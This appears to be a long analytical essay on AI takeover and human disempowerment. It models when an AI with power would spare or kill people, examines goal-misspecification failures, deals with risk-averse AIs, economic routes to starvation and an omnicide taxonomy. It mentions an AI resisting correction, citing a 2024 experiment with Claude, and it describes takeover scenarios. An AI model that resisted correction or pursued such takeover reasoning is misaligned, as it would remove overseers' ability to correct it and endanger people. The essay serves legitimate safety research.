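A lot therefore depends on what AIs would inherit, which is hard to specify. Anyone who values humanity for its complexity has to explain why random noise, which is as complex as anything can be on a standard mathematical measure, isn't just as valuable. *Potentia* avoids such absurdities mainly by being vague. On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested a less drastic successor, a civilisation that grows wiser and uses AI as a set of tools for clearer thinking.

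Émile Torres, a philosopher who opposes every form of replacement, points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AIs but hope to upload their minds or merge with machines. Torres distinguishes people who want such *posthumans* to live alongside ordinary humans from those who want posthumans to take over completely. Torres expects ordinary humans to disappear in either case, because posthumans would have no reason to keep a useless species that used up resources. This prediction depends on what posthumans would want, and Christiano's point about AIs that care slightly about humans applies to posthumans too.

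### Who agreed to this?

A simpler objection is that people alive now have a right not to be killed or have rulers imposed on them, however impressive those rulers are. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) asks where most of humanity's consent comes into plans to give an AI control of the future. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity if "we" were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Her question also applies to that "we", since the people checking the AI's alignment would probably work at a handful of companies.

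Sutton answers that most people have never had much influence. They don't control the atom bombs, and he often feels that citizens don't control their governments either. He thinks people should concentrate on their own lives and families and not feel entitled to decide the whole future. He has a point, but having little say is usually a reason to want more, and many people who can't control a government can still vote it out.

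Sutton's wish for voluntary change would rule out a great deal if he applied it strictly. A law can require individual consent before surgeons turn someone into a machine, but one company can build a superintelligence that affects everybody without their consent. Children born after a handover would have no chance to refuse it. But a succession could respect the rights of everyone alive and still end in human extinction. If people gradually stopped having children, because they preferred the company of AIs or wanted to leave the world to them, the last humans could die of old age after happy lives. Someone could object to this out of loyalty to humankind, but not on the basis of living people's rights alone.

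AIs could have rights too. If they were conscious, keeping them in what Moravec called "disenfranchised bondage" might be a serious wrong, even if they had been designed to like it. That could give them a claim to freedom and perhaps to a share of resources, but not to the whole world.

Public statements often leave it unclear which of these futures the speaker has in mind. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took Musk to be welcoming humanity's replacement. He may have been, but a bootloader normally stays on the machine after the main system starts, so the metaphor could also describe a future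 in which humanity survives.

### Is powerlessness nearly as bad as death?

An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he expected an AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not want this, but thought it "still much better" than everyone dying. Many researchers who study risks to humanity's long-term future put the two outcomes in the same category, because people lose that future in both.

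The philosopher Derek Parfit supplied the reasoning behind this in 1984, when he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that only total extinction ends a history that might otherwise last for billions of years. If most of the value at stake lies in what people could do with the rest of the universe, the same reasoning makes losing control look almost as bad as extinction.

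A hypothetical choice can show how close displacement and extinction are in value. Suppose extinction scores 0, a future under human control scores 1, and displacement, in which people live on without influence, scores *d*. Someone can either accept displacement for certain or take a gamble in which people keep control with probability *q* and otherwise all die. The gamble's expected score is *q*, so it is worth taking if *q* is greater than *d*.

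| Score for living on without influence (*d*) | Why someone might choose it | When the gamble is worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | Value depends on the resources people control, and AIs leave them a billionth | When the chance of keeping control is above one in a billion |
| 0.5 | Present lives and the long-term future both matter a great deal | Above 50% |
| 0.9 | What matters most is that people live, and live well | Above 90% |
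| Below 0 | Life under AI is worse than death | Always |

Few people would accept the choice in the top row. It risks eight billion lives for a two-in-a-billion chance of keeping control, when the alternative would let everyone live. Dying would harm each of those eight billion people, who already exist. But if humanity never settles other galaxies, the people who would have lived there will never exist, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can be harmed by not being born.

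A good life also doesn't seem to require control over the future of civilisation. Medieval peasants had almost no say in who ruled them, but they had friends, music and children they loved. The comparison makes AI rule look slightly better than it would be, because peasants could revolt and their descendants eventually got the vote. People under a permanent AI ruler would have no such prospect, and their good lives would last only as long as the ruler allowed. This is a reason to put *d* well below 1, but not to put it near zero.

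What the AIs are like also affects the comparison. If they were conscious, lived well and carried on much of what people value, the long-term future would not be lost whether humanity was displaced or exterminated. The main difference between the two outcomes would then be whether people lived or died, which makes extinction clearly worse. If the AIs were not conscious, Parfit's reasoning would apply fully, because the rest of the universe would be wasted whether or not people survived on Earth. But the survivors, and any animals with them, might then be the only beings anywhere whose lives could go well or badly, and killing them would remove the last thing of value.

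Killing people is therefore hard to justify even for someone who welcomes succession, because a successor could leave humanity the Earth and still have nearly the whole universe. Killing eight billion people to take the Earth as well would be good evidence that the successor wasn't a worthy one.

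## How the AI's goals decide the outcome

Two AIs could have the same factories, weapons and lead over everyone else, yet one might leave people the Earth while the other took it. The difference would come from their *goal structure*: what each one values, whether it can ever have enough, how patient it is, and how much weight it gives to people.

### A rule for sparing people

Consider an AI that already has effectively all power, so people can neither help it nor threaten it. Let w be the weight it gives to their survival, as a share of the total value it could achieve. Let c be the share of that total it would lose by sparing them. The AI spares people if:

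w > c

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks c is well under a billionth for a patient AI without rivals. The table starts from a billionth and then varies the AI's patience and its competition.

| Case | Weight on survival (w) | Cost of sparing people (c) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent AI | 0 | One billionth | People die |
| AI that cares slightly | One millionth | One billionth | People live |
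| The same AI, discounting the future by 5% a year, with a one-month delay | One millionth | 0.4% | People die |
| The same AI in a race, where sparing people forfeits 30% of its resources | One millionth | 30% | People die |

An AI that is indifferent to humans would kill everyone for a gain of one part in a billion, because it has no reason to turn the gain down. An AI that cares slightly about humans would accept a loss a thousand times as large to keep them alive.

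The impatient AI cares about people just as much, but it values anything it gets next year about 5 per cent less than the same thing now. Pushing all its plans back by a month costs it:

c = 1 − e^(−0.05/12) ≈ 0.0042

That is about four million times what the patient AI loses from the delay. At this discount rate, an AI with w at one millionth would delay its plans for people's sake for about ten minutes. To accept a whole month, it would need a discount rate below roughly 0.0012 per cent a year. Economists often use rates of a few per cent for human decisions, so an AI no more impatient than we are could still refuse to wait a month.

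Impatience also makes a takeover less attractive. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI gains less from winning and is more likely to accept a deal, and *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* says many takeover plans would probably require a fair amount of patience. But sparing people afterwards requires far more patience than taking over. An AI that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would still value a prize five years away at 78 per cent of its full value, so it could be patient enough to take over but too impatient to spare anyone.

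An AI in a race loses more by pausing, because its rivals keep growing. An industry that doubles every two months and stops for one ends up about 29 per cent smaller than it would have been, and if materials go to whoever arrives first, the loss may be permanent. People could then die even if every AI in the race cared about them a great deal. An AI willing to give up 20 per cent of everything it valued to save humanity, for example, would not give up 29 per cent. If the rivals could agree to pause together, each would lose almost nothing, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they could trust each other. Without an agreement, the selection that Hendrycks describes would also favour the AIs that didn't pause.

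The rule assumes that the AI weighs people's survival against everything else it values, and would give people up for a large enough gain elsewhere. It treats w as fixed, but if an AI valued humanity at one solar system's worth of resources, humanity's share would shrink as the AI's empire grew. It also assumes that the AI cares about the people who exist, not some improved version of them, and it ignores whether people might be useful or dangerous to the AI.

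Finally, it assumes that the AI follows through. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that an AI might preserve the Earth if that took a single decision, but fail to do so over a long plan, because each step is another chance to switch to something it values more. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance of switching at each of 300 steps, it would finish the plan about 5 per cent of the time.

### Five ways to fail

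An AI could also value something close to human welfare and get it slightly wrong. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner describe several such errors, using the standard mathematics of economic growth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, begin with an AI that has taken over and has exactly the right goals. At every moment it chooses human consumption C to maximise:

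∫ e^(−ρt) u(C) dt, where dK/dt = Y − C − δK

Here u(C) is the welfare people get from what they consume, and ρ is the rate at which the AI discounts the future. Y is the economy's output, K is its stock of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. Whatever people don't consume goes into building more machines. With these goals, people survive indefinitely and become extremely rich. Growiec and Prettner then change the goals in five ways.

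**No weight on people.** The AI replaces C with C†, something people have no use for, such as paperclips:

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C†) dt, where dK/dt = Y − C† − δK

Human consumption no longer appears in either part, so the AI provides none, and in the model people die at the moment of takeover. In reality, people would take days or weeks to die of thirst and hunger, and an AI that still needed workers would have to feed them for a while. Apart from these delays, the outcome is the one in the first row of the table above.

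**A measure that omits something vital.** People need two kinds of goods, C₁ and C₂, but the AI's measure of welfare includes only the first:

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C₁) dt, where dK/dt = Y − C₁ − C₂ − δK

Suppose an AI's score counts some of the goods people need but leaves out others, such as fresh water, oxygen or a bearable air temperature. Supplying the uncounted goods uses up resources and adds nothing to the score, so the AI supplies only as much of them as it needs to produce the counted ones. People die when the AI discovers how to produce the counted goods without the others, which could be long after the takeover. For example, an AI that counts only food might maintain the atmosphere for as long as crops need it. Once it can make food in sealed tanks, it has no further reason to keep the air breathable.

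This error kills people only because the formula counts goods whether or not anyone is alive to use them. The AI would still get credit for food that nobody ate. If the formula counted only what living people consumed, suffocating them would bring the score to zero, so the AI would keep the oxygen even though nobody had listed it.

**A measure that includes something lethal.** The AI counts a harmful product as part of welfare:

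∫ e^(−ρt) u(C, C†) dt, where dK/dt = Y − C − C† − δK

C† now stands for something deadly. Growiec and Prettner suggest a blissful, addictive drug that nobody had encountered when the AI's values became fixed, or bacteria that are useful for producing energy but kill people. People die when the AI starts making enough of it, either at once or years later.

**Side effects that build up.** The AI measures consumption correctly but misses a danger that grows along with it. Let m be the chance per year that humanity dies out. In one of the versions that Growiec and Prettner use, it rises with the logarithm of consumption:

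m = ε × ln(C)

The number ε sets how dangerous growth is. People who noticed the danger would spend more on safety as they got richer, and might bring the risk back down. An AI whose values became fixed before anyone noticed might spend nothing. There is then no set date of death, but extinction is certain eventually. If consumption grows at a steady rate g from a level at which there is no danger, humanity's expected survival time is:

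√(π / 2εg)

If ε is 0.01, an invented value, and growth is 25 per cent a year, roughly the historical rate of improvement in computing hardware, humanity would last an average of 25 years. At 1.75 per cent a year, the growth rate Growiec and Prettner assume without a takeover, it would last about 95 years. The side effects could include pollution, a rising risk of war, and the loss of purpose and social ties, so people might end up permanently disempowered rather than dead.

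**An AI that stops working.** The AI runs everything well for a time and then shuts down. It might stop because it has altered itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything, or because it expects the future to be worse than nothing. By then nobody understands the machines that supply food and power. Many people would probably die soon afterwards, but some might survive with primitive technology, so this failure is the least likely of the five to cause extinction.

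### Good goals that nobody can correct

The side effects and the lethal drug are both possible even if the AI began with good intentions. Growiec and Prettner give two reasons why good goals might fail later. People may learn something that shows their original idea of a good future was mistaken. The AI may also change its own software or build a successor, and the new system may interpret the same goal differently.

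New facts are dangerous mainly when an AI's goal contains an outdated list of harms. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, the gases seemed ideal because they were neither toxic nor flammable. In 1974 scientists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. An AI that had to protect people from every harm known in 1930 would have kept producing them even after the warning. If its goal had been to protect people's health from any threat, including those discovered later, the discovery alone would have been enough to make it stop.

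An AI would also have a reason to resist correction, just as it would resist retraining. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment that observed this kind of resistance in Anthropic's model Claude. They treat an AI that can't be corrected as certain to end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. If p₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ is the chance that nobody can correct initially good ones, then after a takeover:

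chance of disaster = p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄

Even if developers had a 90 per cent chance of getting an AI's goals right at first, a 50 per cent chance that the goals couldn't be corrected later would make disaster 55 per cent likely. More than four-fifths of that risk would come from AIs with good initial goals. The formula overstates the risk from these AIs, though, because one that can't be corrected may never encounter a fact that makes its goals lethal.

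It is also unclear who should correct mistakes in the AI's goals. After a takeover, people couldn't force any change, so the AI would have to revise its own understanding of what is good for them. But an AI that revises its goals easily could also replace good ones with bad ones, and making it hold its goals more firmly would also preserve any mistakes in them.

### Nearly right and worse than indifference

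Even an AI that knows every fact about people needs a rule for combining their welfare into one measure. Growiec and Prettner compare three rules, each named after a philosopher: maximise total welfare (Jeremy Bentham), average welfare (John Stuart Mill), or the welfare of the worst-off person (John Rawls). The invented numbers below show how each rule would rank three small worlds.

| World | Total | Average | Worst-off person |
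|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people at 10 and one at 2 | 92 | 9.2 | 2 |
| The same world after the unhappy person dies | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Two thousand people at 0.1 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An AI that maximised the total would choose two thousand lives that were barely worth living. An AI that maximised the average would choose the world in which the unhappy person is dead, and so would an AI that considered only the worst-off survivor. Either AI could get the same score by helping him, but killing him might take fewer resources. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI focused on averages might want a small population and could use methods ranging from birth control to killing.

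An AI with a distorted idea of welfare could be worse than an indifferent one because its goals would still involve people. An indifferent AI has no reason to do anything more to people once it has taken the resources they were using. An AI with a distorted idea of welfare might use the resources of whole galaxies to make more people live in conditions that it rated highly but they hated. For example, if it measured happiness by what people reported, it might make them unable to report being unhappy.

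Most mistakes about welfare are much less serious. People already live under governments that misunderstand what they want, but they can complain, move away or vote for someone else. An AI that gave real weight to people's ability to refuse its help would have a similar check on its mistakes, whereas an AI that only maximised a score would treat refusal as an obstacle.

### Goals that can be satisfied

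Since an AI with an unlimited goal always has a use for more resources, developers might try to build AIs that can have enough. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to get less and less value from each extra dollar. In its main example, an AI with x dollars has a utility, or level of satisfaction, of:

u = 1 − e^(−0.01x)

This AI's utility can never exceed 1, and $500 is enough to raise it above 0.99, so the AI would gain almost nothing more by owning the universe.

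Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over and gets nothing if it fails. People offer to pay it to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will keep their word. Forethought calculates that it would cooperate for $394, or about 10 cents a day. With the same odds, an AI that valued every dollar equally would demand about 98 per cent of the universe.

This works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful takeover. The table shows what the example AI would need if it were 95 per cent sure that people would pay.

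| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $75 |
| 90% | $294 |
| 94% | $455 |
| 95% or more | No payment is enough |

The amount people would have to offer an AI stays small until a deal suddenly becomes impossible. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AIs might be past that point, and hopes that people could make deals with weaker ones first and get their help in giving later systems good goals.

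Some AIs might already have goals that take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that wants high marks for its work. Developers could give it high marks whenever they didn't catch it doing anything dangerous. The essay compares the AI's desire to hunger, which can drive decent people to steal but causes little trouble when they have enough to eat. One risk is that an AI may want several things. If 90 per cent of its motivation is a wish for high marks and 10 per cent is a wish for power, satisfying the first leaves it free to concentrate on the second.

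A satisfied AI that had already taken over would lose very little by sparing people, so even a tiny w might be enough. But it might still try to protect what it had. An AI that wanted only a high mark that nobody could ever take away could use the whole world's resources to guard the computer storing the mark. It might then kill or confine people to reduce a one-in-a-million chance of interference to one in a billion. A goal with an end date is safer in this respect, because an AI that wanted a high mark only for today's work would have no reason to guard it after today.

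### Rules against killing

An AI that gives people's lives a high value will still kill if the gain is large enough, and might kill one person to save two. An AI with a firm rule such as "do not kill" would do neither. It would spare people even if that meant giving up 30 per cent of its resources, so the race in the table above would not affect whether it killed them.

Much of the theory about AI and power leaves out firm rules about an AI's own actions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that an agent that seeks power will also tend to disempower others, but it excludes AIs that have preferences about their own actions as well as results. Its argument therefore doesn't show that an AI with a firm rule would break that rule.

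A rule against killing would prevent few of the ways an AI could harm humanity. An AI could take over without killing anyone and then overrule every decision people made. If it didn't count letting someone die as killing, it could buy up the farmland and let people go hungry. It could even cause extinction by preventing births and waiting for the last people to die of old age.

Forbidding the AI to let anyone die would close some of these gaps, but it could give the AI a reason to take control. People die because they drive, drink, climb mountains and start wars, and an AI that had to prevent every avoidable death might stop them from doing any of these things. In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", machines that may not let humanity come to harm quietly take charge of the world economy.

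A rule against taking power from people addresses disempowerment more directly, but it is harder to define. For example, if a ministry asks an AI to run its offices and after twenty years nobody else knows how to, people have lost power even though the AI took only what they gave it.

Small risks are also a problem for firm rules. Almost anything an AI does, including sending out a lorry, has some chance of killing somebody, so a rule that forbade every such risk would prevent nearly all action. If the rule allowed actions with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, the AI could take a hundred million actions just under that limit and expect to kill nearly a hundred people without breaking the rule. The AI might also build a successor without the rule, unless the rule forbade that too.

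### What tests of current models can show

Researchers do not yet know whether today's AI models have lasting final goals, so they can't say which of these forms the goals would take. Evidence on whether models' preferences are consistent is mixed. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes tests in which larger models that preferred A to B and B to C were more likely than smaller ones to prefer A to C as well. However, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found significant incoherence even in the most capable models they tested, although models were less incoherent when they had time to reason.

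Developers may remove some of the inconsistency themselves. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that they increasingly train models to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes, though models' personas still drift during long conversations and tasks. A model that drifted this much would probably struggle to carry out a takeover lasting several years, but companies have a commercial reason to fix the drift.

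A model may also state a preference without acting on it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports this gap in a range of recent models, though it did not test the latest frontier models and warns that goal-seeking could still appear in other settings. Redwood Research's essay describes a small trial in which its author offered Claude Opus 4.6 things it might want. The model reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one of two attempts and refused to choose in the other. It mostly denied having preferences of its own, which could be true, or it could have learned that admitting to unintended preferences is unwelcome.

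Other research has found more limited goals inside models. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studied models writing programs and found internal signals for upcoming steps, such as merging two halves of a sorted list. These signals could trigger the same step in a different programming language, so they represented more than a particular string of words. Such a step takes only a few lines of code, and a model could represent thousands of them without having any goal that lasted beyond the program. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the most capable models behaved very consistently across 16 kinds of prompt, but it tested their beliefs rather than their goals.

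*Institutional AI* offers a little evidence about rules as well, citing a study that tested 51 models on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Proprietary models tended to choose the best overall result, while open-source models leaned more towards following moral rules. But somebody dies in these dilemmas whatever the model answers, so they can't show whether it would refuse to kill when it had another choice.

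None of these studies is precise enough to distinguish a weight of zero from a weight of one millionth, yet that difference decides whether people live or die in the first two rows of the table of cases. The studies also don't establish how a model would discount the future or treat people who could no longer switch it off. Developers might learn more by testing models on long tasks with real trade-offs, provided the models didn't recognise the tests.

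## When losing resources means losing lives

Displacement could kill people even if no AI weighed their survival against its other aims. Most people buy their food, and someone who can no longer earn a wage needs another way to pay for it. She would starve only if her wage fell below what she needs to live on and savings or benefits didn't make up the difference. Food and shelter would also have to become too expensive for her, perhaps because machines' demand for land and energy had driven up prices. And the courts or benefits offices that could enforce her remaining claims would have to be unwilling or unable to help.

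Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps a similar path from lost jobs to unaffordable basic needs. Chin sees little chance of stopping the process at the start, because the abilities that let AI replace workers are also the ones its customers want. Most safeguards would have to come later, in how societies use AI and how they provide for people. Chin cites as a precedent the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares. Prices rebounded in less than half an hour, so the crash is better evidence that automated systems can fail suddenly than that people could lose their livelihoods for good.

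### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative and an absolute form of disempowerment in each of the three systems they study.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are well off, but most activity serves AI | People struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the edge of a mostly machine-made culture | People can't follow the culture around them, and it may exploit them |
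| State | People vote and get good services but can change very little | The state ignores or suppresses people, who lose basic freedoms |

Of these, only absolute disempowerment in the economy would directly cut people off from food. Someone can lose all political freedom and still eat well. Kulveit and colleagues compare people with no say in the economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and housing from systems they don't understand. But a farmer feeds cattle for their meat or milk, and people whose work was worthless would lack even that protection.

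The paper gives two main ways in which a rich economy could stop meeting people's needs. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people use, as people's share of spending shrinks. This could hurt even people who still had money, for example if nobody made spare parts for the local waterworks. Things that mainly take thinking to produce, such as entertainment, could become very cheap, so a person might have plenty of them and still not have enough food.

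### What could replace a lost wage

A wage can't stay far above the cost of having a machine do the same work, so it could fall below subsistence. But *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a model in which total wages can hold up even as the share of tasks left to people approaches zero, if AI makes people productive enough at those tasks or capital grows fast enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share of income, though wages could still fall in some sectors. Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that he estimates about a 33 per cent chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 67 per cent chance within a century.

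Even if wages did fall that low, people with enough capital could live on it, but small savers may fall behind. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell repeats the economist Thomas Piketty's point that rich people's capital tends to grow faster because they save more of their income and earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns, partly because they could hire better managers. If a small saver earns 5 per cent a year and a large one earns 8 per cent, after 30 years the small saver has about four times her original savings and the large one has about ten times his. The small saver is in danger only if the price of what she needs has risen faster than her savings.

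People without capital would need benefits. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that with fast enough growth, the rich could soon afford to support everyone on Earth very comfortably, but that people in power would have less incentive to care about everyone else. They would not necessarily let everyone else starve, since governments already support many people who will never work again, and most voters approve. The safest time to secure such payments would be while workers could still strike and governments still needed their taxes.

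### Competition for land

It seems natural that land would become more expensive as machines made everything else cheap, since people would have more money left to spend on it. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this depends on how much more people buy. In the model, the total rent on a fixed resource such as land is:

rent = (β / γ) × (M − qX)

M is the economy's total stock of other resources, q is the price of machine-made goods and X is the quantity people buy. The ratio β / γ reflects how much people want land compared with direct use of those other resources. Suppose M is 100 and people spend 40 of it on machine-made goods, leaving 60. If the price of these goods falls to a tenth and people buy five times as many, they spend only 20. That leaves 80, so the price of land rises by a third. If they instead buy twenty times as many, they spend 80, which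 leaves 20, and the price of land falls by two-thirds.

Owning land protects people from a rise in its price. In Song's model, if people spend as much on land as they keep of the other resources for direct use (β = γ), someone with a tenth of the average purchasing power and no land can afford 5 per cent of the average amount of land. If she also owns an average plot, she can afford 55 per cent.

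Song's paper is unreviewed, its numerical results are synthetic, and Song relied heavily on AI tools for the derivations. It also assumes that making the automated goods takes no land, which is an important omission for the question of survival. Real data centres and solar farms need land, and machines that build more machines could keep buying it after people had stopped.

A machine economy powered by solar farms on cropland would need all the world's cropland once it used roughly 150 terawatts, seven or eight times as much energy as people use today. The world has about 15 million square kilometres of cropland, and a solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would reach 150 terawatts in under eight years, and at 3 per cent it would take nearly seventy.

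Machines would probably put solar panels in deserts before using the best wheat fields, because deserts are sunnier and cheaper. In parts of the United States, solar companies already offer farmers several times what a field earns from crops, yet panels cover far less than 1 per cent of American farmland. If panels replaced many crops, food would become scarce and the remaining fields would earn more from wheat. This would protect farmland as long as hungry people could pay for food. A government could also protect it by zoning land for food or banning its sale to AI companies.

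### When food takes the whole income

Suppose a woman has a fixed income and spends 10 per cent of it on food, and food prices double every five years. Food takes 20 per cent of her income after five years, 40 per cent after ten and 80 per cent after fifteen. The time until it takes everything is:

years = 5 × log₂(1 / share spent on food now)

For her, this is about 17 years. People who already spend more of their income on food have less time. In the last column, everyone's income rises by 5 per cent a year.

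| Share spent on food now | Fixed income | Income grows by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years | 26 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 8 years |

The bottom row is the most urgent case, because households in the poorest countries often spend half their income on food. The woman in the example would also run short of money before the 17 years were up, because she has to pay for housing too. If rent took another 30 per cent of her income and rose as fast as food, the two together would take all of it in less than seven years.

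This happens only if prices keep rising faster than incomes. A pension that rises with the price of food would prevent it, as would a fixed ration or a vegetable plot large enough to live on. A pension linked to average prices might not, because cheap software and entertainment could hold the average down while food became unaffordable.

In the Bengal famine of 1943, two to three million people died after the price of rice rose much faster than rural wages. The economist Amartya Sen argued that many labourers could no longer afford food, though Bengal had not much less of it than in earlier years. Other scholars think the shortage was worse than he believed. Sen also observed that famines don't happen in working democracies with a free press, because governments that face elections act in time. This safeguard would weaken if AI left voters with little influence over the state.

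### Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended killing

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which people lose their food supply as a side effect of economic growth. By *omnicide* they mean the killing of all or almost all humans, so some of their scenarios might leave survivors. They divide omnicides into five categories by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrate each with a story:

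- Nobody intends it. Machines crowd people out.
- States intend it. Automated drone forces escalate a border conflict into a world war.
- Institutions intend it. A robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen.
- Individuals intend it. Terrorists rehearse the attack in simulated worlds until it works.
- AI intends it. AI systems take power, build an economy that doesn't need people, and then use the remaining humans as raw material.

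In the unintentional story, AI handles most business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots, and more and more countries give them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which later win office themselves. In 2030 robots with legal personhood join the workforce. They give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Before long, robots make up most of the world's workers, customers and voters.

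Farming then becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels. Food runs short, and in some places people are poisoned by pollution that doesn't affect machines. Humans protest, but they are a minority with no money or political power. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining people have starved or died of other side effects.

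The violent protests make it harder to call this unintentional. Hungry people near a field will try to plant it, and they will starve only if someone stops them or the land can no longer grow food. In the story, machines deliberately kill the people who fight back. Critch and Tsimerman can still call the wider disaster unintended, because most of the victims starve and nobody wanted that. But those deaths depend on the machines being willing to use force to keep the land, as well as on the economy.

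Falling wages alone would also do little harm to people who grow their own food, as many families in Africa and Asia do. But they would be in danger if they lost their land, and many have no registered title to it.

People could stop this process at several points without opposing AI in general. They could refuse robots the vote, limit how much land robots could own, or reserve enough farmland to feed everyone. The story is most plausible if AI systems persuade people not to adopt these precautions, or if people adopt them too late to enforce them.

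### Extinction through falling births

Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they focus on killing, which is more abrupt. They apologise in case this is a moral or conceptual failing. But displacement could lower birth rates without starving anyone. If housing and education became too expensive, or people preferred AI companions to human partners, many couples might have one child or none.

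If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before. Eight billion people would become about 8,000 after 20 generations, or 600 years, and the last person would die after roughly a thousand years. South Korea's birth rate has been below one child per woman since 2018, so a whole country can have a rate this low.

Falling births would have to continue everywhere for centuries to cause extinction, and some communities would probably go on having large families. Their descendants would make up more and more of the population, and the decline would eventually stop unless something prevented every such community from growing. For example, none of them might be able to afford enough land to raise their children.

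### Grace on unemployment and extinction

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks it is a mistake to treat losing jobs and dying out as separate problems. She considers what happens if people build AI agents that can do everything better than humans, let them act independently, and fail to give them the right aims. People now get what they want by working, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. If they lost only their jobs, Grace would expect terrible upheaval but probably not extinction. But AI agents that could do everyone's job would probably also be better investors, campaigners and negotiators, so people would lose their other kinds of influence too. The agents' aims could then prevail without a violent takeover, in "a trillion small familiar ways".

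Grace allows two exceptions. People could all lose their jobs and survive if AI cared about them in the right way, and an extremely capable AI could kill everyone before many people had lost their jobs.

The first exception covers more cases than it may seem to. Babies can't work, vote or fight, but they usually survive because their parents look after them and the state steps in if the parents don't. Many pensioners depend on payments from people who are much stronger than they are. So people who can't support or defend themselves can still live well if others do it for them. Today, working adults collect the taxes, pay the pensions and staff the courts. In a fully automated society, machines would do these jobs, and the pensioner's income would depend on whose orders the machines followed.

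If the machines followed laws that people could still change, a retiree would get her pension. If they obeyed a few owners, those owners and anyone they cared about would live, however many people had lost their jobs. Grace's argument leads to extinction only if the machines pursued aims of their own that made no provision for people. Grace has that case in mind, and she is right that in it, losing work and losing everything else could be parts of the same process.

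Unemployment figures could not show which of these cases people were in. If half of all workers lost their jobs, that would show that AI was very capable, but not whether it would keep paying pensions once nobody could force it to. A basic income would solve the immediate problem without making the AI's aims safer. Giving AI the right aims would not ensure that its owners shared what it produced.

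### Owning, controlling and defending

A person *owns* something when the law recognises her claim to it. She *controls* it when she decides how to use it, and she can *defend* it when she, or someone acting for her, can stop others from taking it. A person who meets one of these conditions usually meets the other two, but not always.

| | Owns it? | Controls it? | Can defend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
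| A child who has inherited a house | Yes | No, a trustee does | Yes, through the courts |
| A small shareholder in a large company | Yes, a share | Hardly at all | Yes, through the courts |
| An army occupying a foreign city | No | Yes | Yes, by force |
| A person who owns robots that no longer obey anyone | Yes, on paper | No | Only if the robots, or stronger machines, respect the law |

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, describes large technology companies as early versions of artificially intelligent agents. These companies accumulate wealth and spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves, while their shareholders have very limited control. But shareholders can still sell their shares or sue, because human officials enforce the law.

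In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that people would stay in charge by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start. According to Kulveit and colleagues, he compares them to the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats' decline was relative, since many stayed rich and courts continued to protect their estates.

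Like Robin Hanson, Guive Assadi expects AIs that own property to uphold the laws that also protect people's property. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that every working complex economy, including those of countries that call themselves socialist, depends on secure property rights. In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), he discusses why AIs might fear that they would be robbed next if they robbed people. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it may want the law to protect owners who have fallen behind.

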